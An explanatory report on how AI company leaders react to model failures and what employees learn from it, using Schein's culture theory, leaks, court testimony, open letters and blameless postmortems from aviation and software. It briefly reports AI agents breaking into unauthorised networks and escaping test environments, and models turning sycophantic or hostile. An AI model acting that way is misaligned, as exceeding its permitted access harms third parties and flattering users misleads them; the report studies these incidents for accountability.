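# How AI company leaders respond to public model failures, and what employees learn from it

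## Why do employees learn from how leaders react to a failure?

AI models sometimes behave in ways their developers did not intend. For example, a chatbot may insult its users, an image generator may produce absurd pictures of historical figures, or an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line) may break into a network it was not authorized to access. The company's leaders then have to explain the failure and decide whether to blame anyone and whether to change anything. They are mostly addressing customers, regulators and journalists, but their employees are listening too, and some of them know much more about what happened than anyone outside the company. Employees will also find the next problem and decide whether to mention it.

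The best-known theory of what employees learn from leaders' reactions to a failure comes from Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT's Sloan School of Management who advised companies and watched their executives in meetings. In *Organizational Culture* (1990), Schein defined culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group works out while coping with its problems, finds good enough to rely on, and teaches to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel. These assumptions are the deepest of three levels. The middle level is the values that members profess, and the surface level is what a visitor can see, such as the office layout and the dress code. *The Concept of Organizational Culture*, the opening chapter of his book on culture and leadership, uses the term "espoused values" for principles that a group announces publicly. An AI company's charter or safety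 policy would count as one of these. It may not match the assumptions people actually work by, so a new employee can't rely on it to learn whether safety really outranks a launch date.

Schein thought employees learn what an organisation values by watching what its leaders do. He called the leader behaviours that teach this "embedding mechanisms". A later chapter of the book, *How Leaders Embed and Transmit Culture*, lists six primary ones: what leaders regularly pay attention to, measure and control; how they react to critical incidents and crises; how they allocate resources; what they deliberately model, teach and coach; how they allocate rewards and status; and whom they recruit, select, promote and excommunicate. Formal statements of philosophy come last on a separate, secondary list. Schein argued that in a young company these statements work only where they agree with the leader's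 conduct, and that otherwise people ignore them or fight over them.

### How a crisis teaches

People learn more from a crisis than from an ordinary week because they are frightened. Strong emotion makes the learning more intense, and people are motivated to learn because they want the anxiety to stop. The group tends to remember and repeat whatever it learns to do to reduce the anxiety, and can easily keep doing it after it stops being useful. Schein described a company that nearly went bankrupt making over-engineered, expensive products and saved itself with a cheaper one of lower quality. Some years later the market wanted the better product again, but the company could not get past its memory of nearly going bankrupt.

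Schein's 1990 article illustrates how one incident can turn into a rule with a training group in which a member attacks the leader in front of everyone. If the leader hits back, the others keep quiet or approve, and the attacker apologises, the group has the beginnings of a norm that nobody attacks the leader. The bystanders' silence helps create that norm. If the same thing happens again, the norm may become a belief, and eventually an assumption that no one thinks to discuss. If the leader and group consistently responded differently, they would end up with a different norm.

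In Schein's best-known business example, a young IBM executive made bad decisions that cost the company several million dollars. Tom Watson Jr., the head of IBM, summoned him, and he arrived expecting to lose his job. Watson, so the story goes, told him that "we have just spent a couple of million dollars educating you". Other employees could see that Watson kept the man on. That was stronger evidence of IBM's commitment to developing its people than a sentence in a handbook, which IBM could have printed without risking anything.

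That is only a story, though, and Schein warned that stories about leaders get distilled and misread. His less flattering account of a bank president is probably better evidence, because he had worked with the man. The president publicly insisted that he wanted his subordinates to think for themselves. When one of them tried to assert himself at a meeting of the whole staff and made some silly errors in a presentation, the president laughed at him and ridiculed him. The president apologised later, but by then the others had concluded that he was not serious about delegating to them, and the apology did not repair the damage.

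Employees also learn from what leaders let pass. At Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker that Schein advised, the founder Ken Olsen rarely commented on cost overruns or late schedules as long as the manager seemed to be in control. Employees inferred, correctly in Schein's view, that a good product mattered far more than a cheap one. Employees can therefore also learn from a leader's silence after a model misbehaves. And since a crisis is partly whatever leaders define as one, employees can learn from which failures leaders treat as crises.

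The claim rests largely on case observation by Schein and other consultants, a method that Schein himself said lacked the rigour of quantitative hypothesis testing. Schneider, González Romá and colleagues (2017) reviewed five decades of research and found firm evidence that leaders shape what staff consider important at work. This evidence included a field experiment on attention to safety, but the experiment did not concern reactions to a crisis. They also saw "scant knowledge" of how culture changes over time.

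The effect probably also varies between companies. Schein thought that leaders' conduct matters most while an organisation is young, and that structures and procedures largely maintain the culture of a mature one. By that reasoning, a remark from the head of a start-up should teach its staff more than the same remark would at Microsoft or Google. Employees also learn from their colleagues. Schein worked for years with a power utility whose electrical workers had a strong norm against reporting spills if the report would embarrass their group. Management, facing criminal charges over unreported asbestos, told everyone to report hazards. Employees came to report environmental events routinely, but some safety problems persisted where speaking up meant exposing a workmate. An AI company has subcultures too, so its researchers and product managers may draw different lessons from the same speech.

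### Where a model failure comes from

A model failure occurs when an AI model, in testing or after deployment, behaves in a way its developer did not intend and the behaviour becomes a public or internal incident. In most engineering, investigators can hope to trace a fault to a part that somebody designed. This is harder with a language model because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line, and the cause could lie in several stages of its development.

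One source of failure is the training data. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it, and picks up falsehoods and prejudices along with grammar and facts. In post-training, developers then shape the model's behaviour with examples and reward signals, which can have unintended effects. For example, rewarding answers that users like may produce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. Another source is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer gives the model before the user's message. It is ordinary text, and a single employee with the right access can change it in minutes. Every other source is a product decision. Someone chooses which filters to run, whether the model can search the web or execute commands, whether children may use it, and when to launch.

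Most failures have causes at more than one of these stages, so a leader who explains an incident has to choose which cause to emphasise, and that choice affects who gets blamed. If the leader blames the training data, nobody at the company need feel accused. Blaming an unauthorised edit to the system prompt implicates one employee. Blaming a premature launch implicates whoever set the date, who is quite likely the leader. Employees who worked on the model can often judge which cause mattered most, and so notice when a leader has picked the convenient one.

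Many AI companies also practise iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, finding problems in use and then improving the safeguards. There is a serious argument for this, since a few hundred testers cannot try everything that millions of users will. But because failures are expected under this policy, leaders can present any failure as a sign that the policy is working. Whether employees should accept that explanation depends on whether the safeguards then improve.

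### Three kinds of response

In a learning response, leaders treat the failure as information, name its causes and change a process. Engineers do this in writing with the blameless postmortem, in which they look for causes in systems and assume that people acted reasonably on what they knew. One would expect employees to learn that bad news is useful and that bringing it is safe. When a team shares the belief that it is safe, psychologists call this psychological safety. *Leadership as decision architecture*, a paper on physical restraint in human services, similarly proposes that a leader who looks for systemic causes when reviewing an incident affects which options staff think they have in the next emergency and how risky it seems to depart from their training. The paper offers this as a research agenda, so this too is a hypothesis.

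When a leader blames someone for a failure, what employees learn probably depends on who is blamed. If it is an employee or a contractor, everyone else learns to stay well away from failures and to keep evidence that they weren't at fault. Schein saw something similar at Steinbergs, a chain of stores whose founder, Sam Steinberg, would impulsively fire young managers in a crisis and then sometimes have to try to rehire them. The company ended up with distrust and low commitment, and good people left when they found something better. If the leader blames users or critics, employees will probably learn that complaints are treated as hostile, and that they would sound like opponents if they raised the same ones. A leader who blames someone may still be right, because sometimes one person did break the rules.

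A minimising response presents the failure as small, expected, exaggerated or already over. Employees may learn from it that such problems are not worth delaying a release for, or that their leader does not want to hear about them. But reassurance can also teach them that their leader will look after them. Schein describes how, when Digital Equipment was in difficulty, Olsen told both employees and the outside world that things were not as bad as they seemed, and said that the company would slow its hiring so that nobody need worry about layoffs. Schein read this as the act of a supportive father, and as proof that the company meant what it said about being a family. The lesson employees take depends heavily on what they are anxious about, and the wording alone does not determine it. Olsen's staff feared for their jobs, which his message addressed, but an engineer who fears that a model is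 unsafe will get little comfort from hearing that the press has overreacted.

All of these expected lessons are predictions from the theory. They are not findings about AI companies.

The labels also apply to particular statements, not to people. In a single week, the same leader can publish a careful list of causes, complain that users provoked the model on purpose, and tell a staff meeting that the failure will be forgotten in a month. Schmidt and Slaughter (2017), in *A Strategic Leader's Guide to Transforming Culture in Large Organizations*, apply Schein's theory to the American military and warn that when leaders' stated vision and the embedding mechanisms diverge, subordinates no longer know what the boss values. Schein expected people in that position to rely on other signals or their own experience, and to form more varied assumptions. When a leader is inconsistent, there may therefore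 be no single lesson for employees to learn.

### What to ask of each episode

It helps to distinguish between what leaders said outside the company, what they told their staff, what they changed, and what the staff concluded.

Public statements are the easiest of leaders' reactions to find and the most heavily edited. Employees also read them and can compare them with the internal memo. If the memo is franker, they may learn that leaders are candid only with insiders. They may wonder whether an apology was meant only for the public if the memo is more guarded than the statement.

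If Schein is right that employees learn more from what leaders do than from what they say, the changes leaders make after a failure deserve more weight than their statements. Such changes include a new test before release, a delay, a larger budget for a safety team, or a promotion for the person who raised the alarm. They also have to last. Schein describes a manager at Digital Equipment who would demand total support for an important initiative and then launch another two weeks later, without saying whether people should drop the old one. People two and three levels down increasingly relied on their own judgment.

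The conclusions that staff drew are the hardest thing to establish. An outsider who infers them from the leader's words is assuming that staff learned what the words suggest, which is the point in question. The bank president's staff heard him apologise, and anyone who had only read the apology would have guessed wrong about what they learned.

| Company | Date | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | March 2016 | The chatbot Tay posted racist and abusive messages on Twitter |
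| Meta | November 2022 | Galactica, a language model for science, produced false but authoritative-sounding text |
| Microsoft | February 2023 | Bing's chatbot turned hostile towards users |
| Google | February 2024 | Gemini generated historically inaccurate images of people |
| Character.AI | October 2024 (lawsuit) | A chatbot harmed a 14-year-old who died by suicide, according to his family |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | An update made GPT-4o sycophantic |
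| xAI | May 2025 | Grok raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations |
| xAI | July 2025 | Grok praised Hitler |
| OpenAI | August 2025 (lawsuit) | ChatGPT harmed a 16-year-old who died by suicide, according to his family |
| OpenAI | July 2026 | AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test |
| Anthropic | July 2026 (disclosure) | Claude models broke into three organisations during tests |

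## How can outsiders find out what staff learned?

Employees who draw a conclusion from how their boss handled a failure usually tell a colleague or a spouse, not the public. Outsiders see only what somebody leaked, published, told a reporter or swore to in court.

### Leaks

A leaked memo or a recording of a staff meeting is good evidence of what leaders told employees, but poor evidence of how employees interpreted it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports, based on internal Slack messages, that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of a company blog post on 1 June 2026. This doesn't tell us how many people read the post or believed it. Other internal documents never reached ordinary staff. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an email in which Microsoft's Kevin Scott told fellow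 executives why he thought OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Scott wrote it within days of the firing, so his account was not shaped by hindsight, but it shows only what one executive thought.

Leaked chat messages are more useful because employees write them. The Slack messages at OpenAI were about politics, not a model failure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums) that opposes AI regulation. According to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), engineers and researchers were furious and warned that talented people would leave for Anthropic. Brockman then dropped the second half of the payment.

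The leaked messages are useful evidence because employees wrote them to each other at the time, but they may not represent what most staff thought. The leaker chose which ones to share, and an angry thread makes a better story than widespread indifference. Employees also know that their managers can read Slack, so they may hold back. The same cautions apply to the messages that leaked from xAI after Grok's failures. Emarat Al Youm was summarising Semafor's story, so the two articles count as one source.

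### Resignations and testimony

People who resign can be blunter. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said that safety culture and processes there had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). But he described a drift "over the past years", so we can't tie his criticism to one failure or one speech. He also joined Anthropic, a competitor.

The larger problem is that people who leave differ from people who stay, and only those who leave write resignation essays. Fortune reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August 2024. Some of those who stayed presumably thought the company was handling safety well enough, and some may have been just as unhappy as Leike but hoped to fix things from inside.

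Court testimony is useful because witnesses can be punished for lying and the other side can question them. The main example is Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission, which went to trial in spring 2026. Some of the testimony concerns how leaders treated failures to follow a safety process, rather than cases of a model misbehaving. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified about the release of GPT-4 in India before an internal safety board had reviewed it, and about the need to set strong precedents. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said in a deposition that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip that kind of review.

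Tasha McCauley, who was on the board that fired Altman, gave the testimony closest to Schein's theory that employees learn from the conduct a leader models. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that she said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others were "copying" what she regarded as Altman's dishonesty. But McCauley was passing on what other people had told the board. She also said that directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". A recording of one of those calls would be much better evidence of what the two men told staff.

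Lawyers choose witnesses to win cases, so one side's selection can mislead. Musk's team called Campbell, but OpenAI's lawyers then got her to say that, in her speculative opinion, OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Murati wanted Altman to stay as chief executive despite her complaints, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. People who stay at a company have interests too, and Joshua Achiam of OpenAI acknowledged under cross-examination that his equity was worth more than $10 million, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but that did not settle whether McCauley had described the culture correctly.

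### Anonymous comments, surveys and investigators

Some employees will speak only if they aren't named. A week after Altman's return in 2023, an unnamed senior OpenAI employee said that staff were "still in the dark about a lot of things", according to Semafor's *The reason behind Sam Altman's ouster leaves OpenAI staff uneasy*. The reporter presumably knew who the employee was, but readers can't judge how typical that person is.

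Review sites such as Glassdoor are weaker still, because no reporter has questioned the writer. An overall rating also mixes views about pay, hours and managers, so a drop after an incident may have nothing to do with the incident. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. The comments on the letter have a similar weakness. A copy of the signatures and comments, made on the day the letter came out (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), includes an unnamed Meta employee who thought people had exaggerated the advanced security capabilities of frontier models. Readers can't tell whether this employee is an expert in computer security or works in advertising sales.

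A staff survey would avoid most of these problems, because it also reaches people who are content, or who would never talk to a journalist. Ideally the company would ask the same question before and after a failure, such as whether staff can report a problem without harming their careers. Employees would have to believe their answers were anonymous, and the company would have to publish the results even if they were embarrassing, which few companies have much reason to do.

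Outside investigators may get further if a company lets them see internal records. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", with exceptions such as the designs of its models. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, describes both arrangements. It also includes METR's statement that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share, so the company still has some control over what outsiders learn. An investigator with this sort of access could also ask employees what they concluded from their chief executive's behaviour, which is a separate task from assessing safety systems.

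### Who keeps quiet

Some former employees say nothing because they signed non-disparagement terms, which forbid them to criticise the company. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to accept such terms for life by threatening equity they had already earned. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat. The company said it would not take away anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the terms.

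The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), complaining that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns". Six withheld their names, according to The Hill. They asked companies for four commitments, listed by VentureBeat, including one to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements when the criticism concerned risk.

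Since then, some OpenAI employees have become much more open about their views of the company. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, wrote on Twitter that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say it, in a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Since January 2026, California has also forbidden developers of the most advanced models to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, though the law doesn't give those staff a general right to talk to journalists.

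Confidentiality rules still apply, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni over their handling of sensitive information. The company denied that it had fired anyone for raising safety concerns, and the three dispute its account. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This may well be true, but they were describing other people's fears and had an obvious stake in the matter. thezvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, agreed with the decision, or been told by a lawyer to keep quiet.

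### Did they learn it from the response?

Suppose an engineer says that launch dates matter more than safety at her company, a month after the chief executive played down a failure. Saying that she learned this from his response is a causal claim. It means that she would believe this less firmly, or not at all, if he had responded differently. But she may have believed it for years, or learned it from another event that month, such as a cut to the safety team's budget.

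*Pacing the Frontier* illustrates how hard it is to tell whether an incident, or the way leaders handled it, persuaded employees to sign a letter. As 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* pointed out, the letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. But Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic explained his signature by linking to an essay dated 19 March, four months before the break-in.

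Jacob Coxon is a similar case. He resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives (Fortune, 2026). His worry about the pace of AI development can't have come from the way Anthropic's leaders handled their own models' break-ins, because his name was on the July letter two days before Anthropic disclosed them. Anthropic's response might still have strengthened his view or settled his decision to leave.

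Employees' statements from before and after a company's response would help a lot, especially if they came from the same people. The super PAC dispute at OpenAI comes close to providing them. According to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. On 1 June, OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the super PAC. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, then said he was happy the company had put out the statement and disliked a lot of what he had heard about the super PAC. We don't know whether his view of OpenAI's leaders changed.

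Independent accounts from several witnesses also help, as do changes in what employees do. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules. Donating costs more than posting a comment, and the gifts appear in public records. To connect them to OpenAI's June statement, though, outsiders would need to know which were made after it. After a model failure, the most relevant change would be in how often employees report problems, but reports can fall either because there are fewer problems or because people are afraid.

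### What do 394 signatures show?

Korbak and colleagues reported that 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Palazzolo put the company's workforce at roughly 4,500 in *OpenAI*, a chart of the company's leadership last updated on 16 July 2026. By these figures, about 8.8% of employees signed.

The true share could be lower because the company was growing quickly. In March, Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees during the year, and 394 signatures would be only 4.9% of that. The number of signatures was also rising, and akrolsmir's copy lists 330 from OpenAI on the first day, or 7.3% of 4,500. A headcount and a signature count from the same date would give a better estimate, but a range of 5% to 9% is good enough for most purposes. The share among researchers is probably higher, since a workforce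 of this size includes many salespeople and administrators who had less reason to sign.

The figure shows that several hundred people at OpenAI were willing to support a public request for the means to slow AI development. They weren't necessarily defying their leaders. The company's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety all signed, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement from OpenAI supporting the letter's aim. We also can't assume that the other 91% disagreed, since some may not have seen the letter and others may worry about AI but distrust the government.

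Outsiders also can't tell from a signature why someone signed. Campbell told the jury in the Musk trial that she signed a 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return only because she feared that employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Anyone counting signatures would have counted her as an Altman supporter. Of the 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, 70 left a public comment, and many of them wrote about competition between companies or countries. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, did call the Hugging Face break-in a warning sign, but he was drawing a lesson from what another company's models did, not from how its leaders reacted.

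Comparing companies makes it even harder to attribute the signatures to OpenAI's response. On the first day, Anthropic had 533 signers and OpenAI had 330, even though Anthropic had not yet disclosed any break-ins of its own. The letter is therefore some evidence of what OpenAI's employees believed in July 2026, but it shows almost nothing about what they had learned from their leaders' reaction to the failure.

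### Grading the evidence

Evidence about what staff concluded from a leader's response can be direct, indirect or absent.

| Grade | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Employees' own words or conduct, after the response and clearly about it | Wolfe's comment on OpenAI's June statement |
| Indirect | Employees' words or conduct with no clear link to the response, or someone else's account of what they thought | The 394 signatures; McCauley's account of a "toxic culture" |
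| None | Only what leaders said or did | Kwon's preview of the blog post |

Direct evidence covers only the employees it comes from, so we can't infer the views of 4,500 people from Wolfe's comment. To establish that anyone learned something new, we would also need some evidence of what the same people thought or did before the response.

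## What is a blameless postmortem, and can it be applied to an AI model?

When software fails, engineers often write a postmortem, a document that records what happened, why it happened and what they will change. In a blameless postmortem, they look for faults in the system rather than for someone to blame. Software engineers borrowed the idea from industries where mistakes can kill people, particularly aviation, and brought it with them to AI companies.

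### Aviation

Countries that investigate plane crashes try to keep the investigation separate from decisions about who should pay or go to prison. Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the sole aim is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not apportion blame or liability, as the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, explains in *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. It should produce a preliminary report within 30 days, and ICAO encourages it to publish a final one within 12 months.

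In the United States, a section of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars litigants from using any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in a civil action for damages. This protection has a large gap, because the bar does not cover individual investigators' factual reports (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

The separation can also break down. Sidney Dekker's *Just culture* (2008) describes a 1995 crash in New Zealand that killed four people. Investigators gave the cockpit voice recorder to prosecutors, and the pilots, who had survived, faced manslaughter charges. Other pilots sued to keep the recording from the police and lost. Pilots then began disabling the recorders on their flights, which would have left investigators with less evidence after another crash.

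Crashes are rare, and other crews have often made the same mistake before without crashing. In 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood air traffic control. A United Airlines crew had earlier made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain, but United's pilots had no way to warn TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in 1975.

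The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current terms. Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics, may report an actual or potential safety problem. Reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, rather than to the FAA, which can fine pilots and suspend their certificates. NASA stamps the slip that identifies the reporter, returns it without keeping a copy, and deletes any other details that might reveal who was involved. But it passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still on them.

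Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA promises not to use the report against them, but it may hear about the same violation from someone else. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
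- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The stamped slip proves that the pilot reported in time. The immunity covers near misses but not accidents. Most of the AI failures in this report had already become public, and some had allegedly contributed to a death, so they resemble accidents more than near misses. A scheme like NASA's would be most useful for problems that employees of AI companies notice before anyone else does.

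But copying it inside one company would be difficult. James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, noted that anonymity is almost impossible to guarantee in a small company. The same is presumably true of a small post-training team, where everyone knows who ran which experiment.

### Software

John Allspaw, who ran engineering teams at the online marketplace Etsy, made an influential case for blameless postmortems in a 2012 essay, *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, which he later reposted on his blog, Kitchen Soap. He argued mainly that engineers who expect a reprimand will leave out details. Managers will then know less about how people really do the work, and the hidden conditions that caused the failure will remain until they lead to another failure. Allspaw therefore wanted engineers to be able to say, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they saw,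 and what they had expected and assumed.

He also distinguished between "first stories" and "second stories", terms from the book *Behind Human Error*. In a first story, somebody made a mistake and should have been more careful. A second story explains why the action seemed sensible at the time, since the engineer would not otherwise have taken it. Allspaw denied that this approach frees engineers from accountability, because they have to explain what they did and help prevent a recurrence. The essay contained little practical advice, as Etsy (2016) acknowledged when it published a guide for people who run postmortem meetings.

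Much of the practical detail comes from Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's book on site reliability engineering, the job of keeping large online services running. Put together with Etsy's practice, the method has six steps:

1. The team decides in advance which events will trigger a postmortem. Google's triggers include visible downtime beyond a set threshold, any loss of data, and any failure that the monitoring missed. Etsy holds one when the outcome of an event surprised people, according to Etsy's *Blameless problem solving*.
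2. The people involved reconstruct a timeline together.
3. They identify the contributing causes, and ask why someone had incomplete or wrong information.
4. They agree on actions to prevent a recurrence, each with an owner who has to get it done.
5. Senior engineers review the draft. They check, among other things, that the explanation goes deep enough and that the fixes have the right priority.
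6. The team circulates the result as widely as is useful and files it where others can find it. Some Google teams hold reading clubs for old postmortems, and new engineers re-enact past incidents.

Google also describes what its leaders do, which matters more for what employees learn. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described a release that had taken down a critical service for four minutes. He had tested it thoroughly, and he rolled it back at once. He received two small bonuses from colleagues and applause from thousands of people, including the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The bonuses and applause are close to what Schein calls an embedding mechanism, because everyone could see who was rewarded and for what. But the engineer was easy to applaud, since he had done almost everything right and the outage was brief. Employees would learn more from how the founders treated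 someone whose mistake had caused a month of bad headlines.

In *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, Chad Dickerson, then Etsy's chief executive, described engineers who, without a meeting, emailed colleagues to explain a mistake and warn them against repeating it. He took this as proof that the culture was sustaining itself. An executive's praise for his own company's culture is weak evidence, but frightened employees would be unlikely to send such emails.

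### Just culture

Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents, thought a no-blame culture was "neither feasible nor desirable". A small share of unsafe acts are reckless or malicious, and employees would not take a company seriously if it forgave those. He argued instead for a just culture, in which people trust that they can report honest errors and also know which behaviour is unacceptable.

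To tell the two apart, Reason proposed a series of questions. Did the person intend the act and its consequences? Had they taken drugs or alcohol? Did they knowingly break a safety procedure, and was that procedure available, workable and correct? For the remaining cases, he recommended the substitution test, which he credited to Neil Johnston. This involves imagining someone else with similar training and experience in the same position, knowing only what the person knew at the time. If the substitute would probably have done the same, blaming the person only hides a fault in the system. Reason also suggested asking the person's peers whether they could be sure of not making the same error. NHS Improvement, a body within England's health service, included the test in its guide for managers.

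One of Dekker's cases shows how the test works. Near the end of an operation, an anaesthetist meant to reverse a patient's paralysis but gave more of the paralysing drug, because the two vials sat side by side in a drawer and had the same yellow labels and caps. The patient was unharmed. When the anaesthetist told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake. He therefore passes the test easily, and the hospital should change the vials or the drawer. But none of his colleagues had spoken up before, so nobody had changed anything.

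Dekker doubts that any test can find the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Answering each of Reason's questions requires another judgment, such as whether someone who departed from a procedure violated it or sensibly adapted it because it didn't fit. Dekker thinks culpability is something people assign after the act rather than a property of the act itself, so the important question is who draws the line. He recommends that organisations decide who will do this beforehand, involve the person's peers, and consider having someone other than the direct manager handle the case first. In an interview with AHRQ, a US government healthcare research agency, he said that Americans typically treat just culture as a way to hold employees accountable.

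His philosophical claim is stronger than he needs. Even if sabotage is wrong whoever judges it, most incidents are much less clear, and how they are judged depends a lot on whether the judge is a fellow engineer or the executive who wanted the product released quickly.

### When the failing part is a model

Nearly all of this applies when an AI product fails because a server crashed or somebody edited the wrong file, but it applies less well when the model itself is at fault.

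A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then picks one at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. An engineer who tries a user's prompt and gets a good answer has learned very little. If a fault appears in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears in 0.8% of runs, 100 attempts give only a 55% chance of seeing it, and it takes about 373 to reach 95%. For the same reason, 100 clean runs after a fix are poor evidence that the fault has gone. A postmortem on a model therefore needs the fault's rate before and after the change, as well as a timeline.

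Finding the cause can be even harder. The rewards in post-training often come from a second model trained to predict what human raters prefer. Engineers can read its scores, but they can't directly inspect what it is responding to. If they suspect a reward made a chatbot flatter people, they could train another version without it and see whether the flattery disappears, but this is expensive, and the result may be unclear if several changes interacted. OpenAI had this difficulty in explaining the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Google's reviewers ask whether the root cause is deep enough, but engineers investigating a model will often have only a best guess at the cause.

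There may also be no agreed standard for judging the model's behaviour. Engineers can usually agree on whether a service is down, but they may not agree on how much warmth amounts to flattery or whether an answer about immigration is biased. Some developers publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but general principles leave many cases open. If the company set no standard beforehand, its leaders can decide after the complaints arrive whether anything went wrong, which is Dekker's problem again. Etsy's trigger may therefore suit models better than a threshold, since employees can be surprised by behaviour that nobody thought to write a rule about.

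Saying "the model went rogue" treats the model as the careless employee. It is a first story, because it blames whatever was closest to the accident and stops there. A second story would cover what the developers rewarded, which tools they gave the model, what they tested and who decided it was ready. People are probably most tempted to blame the model when it is an AI agent like those that broke into other organisations in 2026, because its behaviour looks so much like a person's. Blamelessness is meant to get frank accounts from people who are afraid of losing their jobs, and models aren't in that position.

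### Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is an unusually detailed public example from an AI company. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude, Anthropic's model, was giving worse answers. The company traced the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the model. Nothing had gone wrong in Claude's training, so this was a fairly easy case for a blameless postmortem.

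The complaints began in early August, but Anthropic's staff at first found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. The company started investigating in late August because the complaints continued and became more frequent. It does not mention a threshold that triggered the investigation. On 12 September, it promised on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), to publish a postmortem, and it did so five days later.

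The timeline is good. On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. The routing was also "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too.

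A faulty configuration on 25 August made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Another change, which Anthropic dates to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another, sometimes excluded the most probable next word from the model's options.

The account of the dropped words is an excellent second story about contributing causes. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable word in one setting, and they installed a workaround. They later found that parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and so gave different results for which word was most probable. In August they fixed this and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words quickly. Any competent engineer might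 have removed the workaround, so whoever did passes the substitution test, and Anthropic didn't name anyone.

Anthropic was also frank about why it took so long to find the bugs. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Staff knew about the complaints online but had no clear way to connect them to particular changes.

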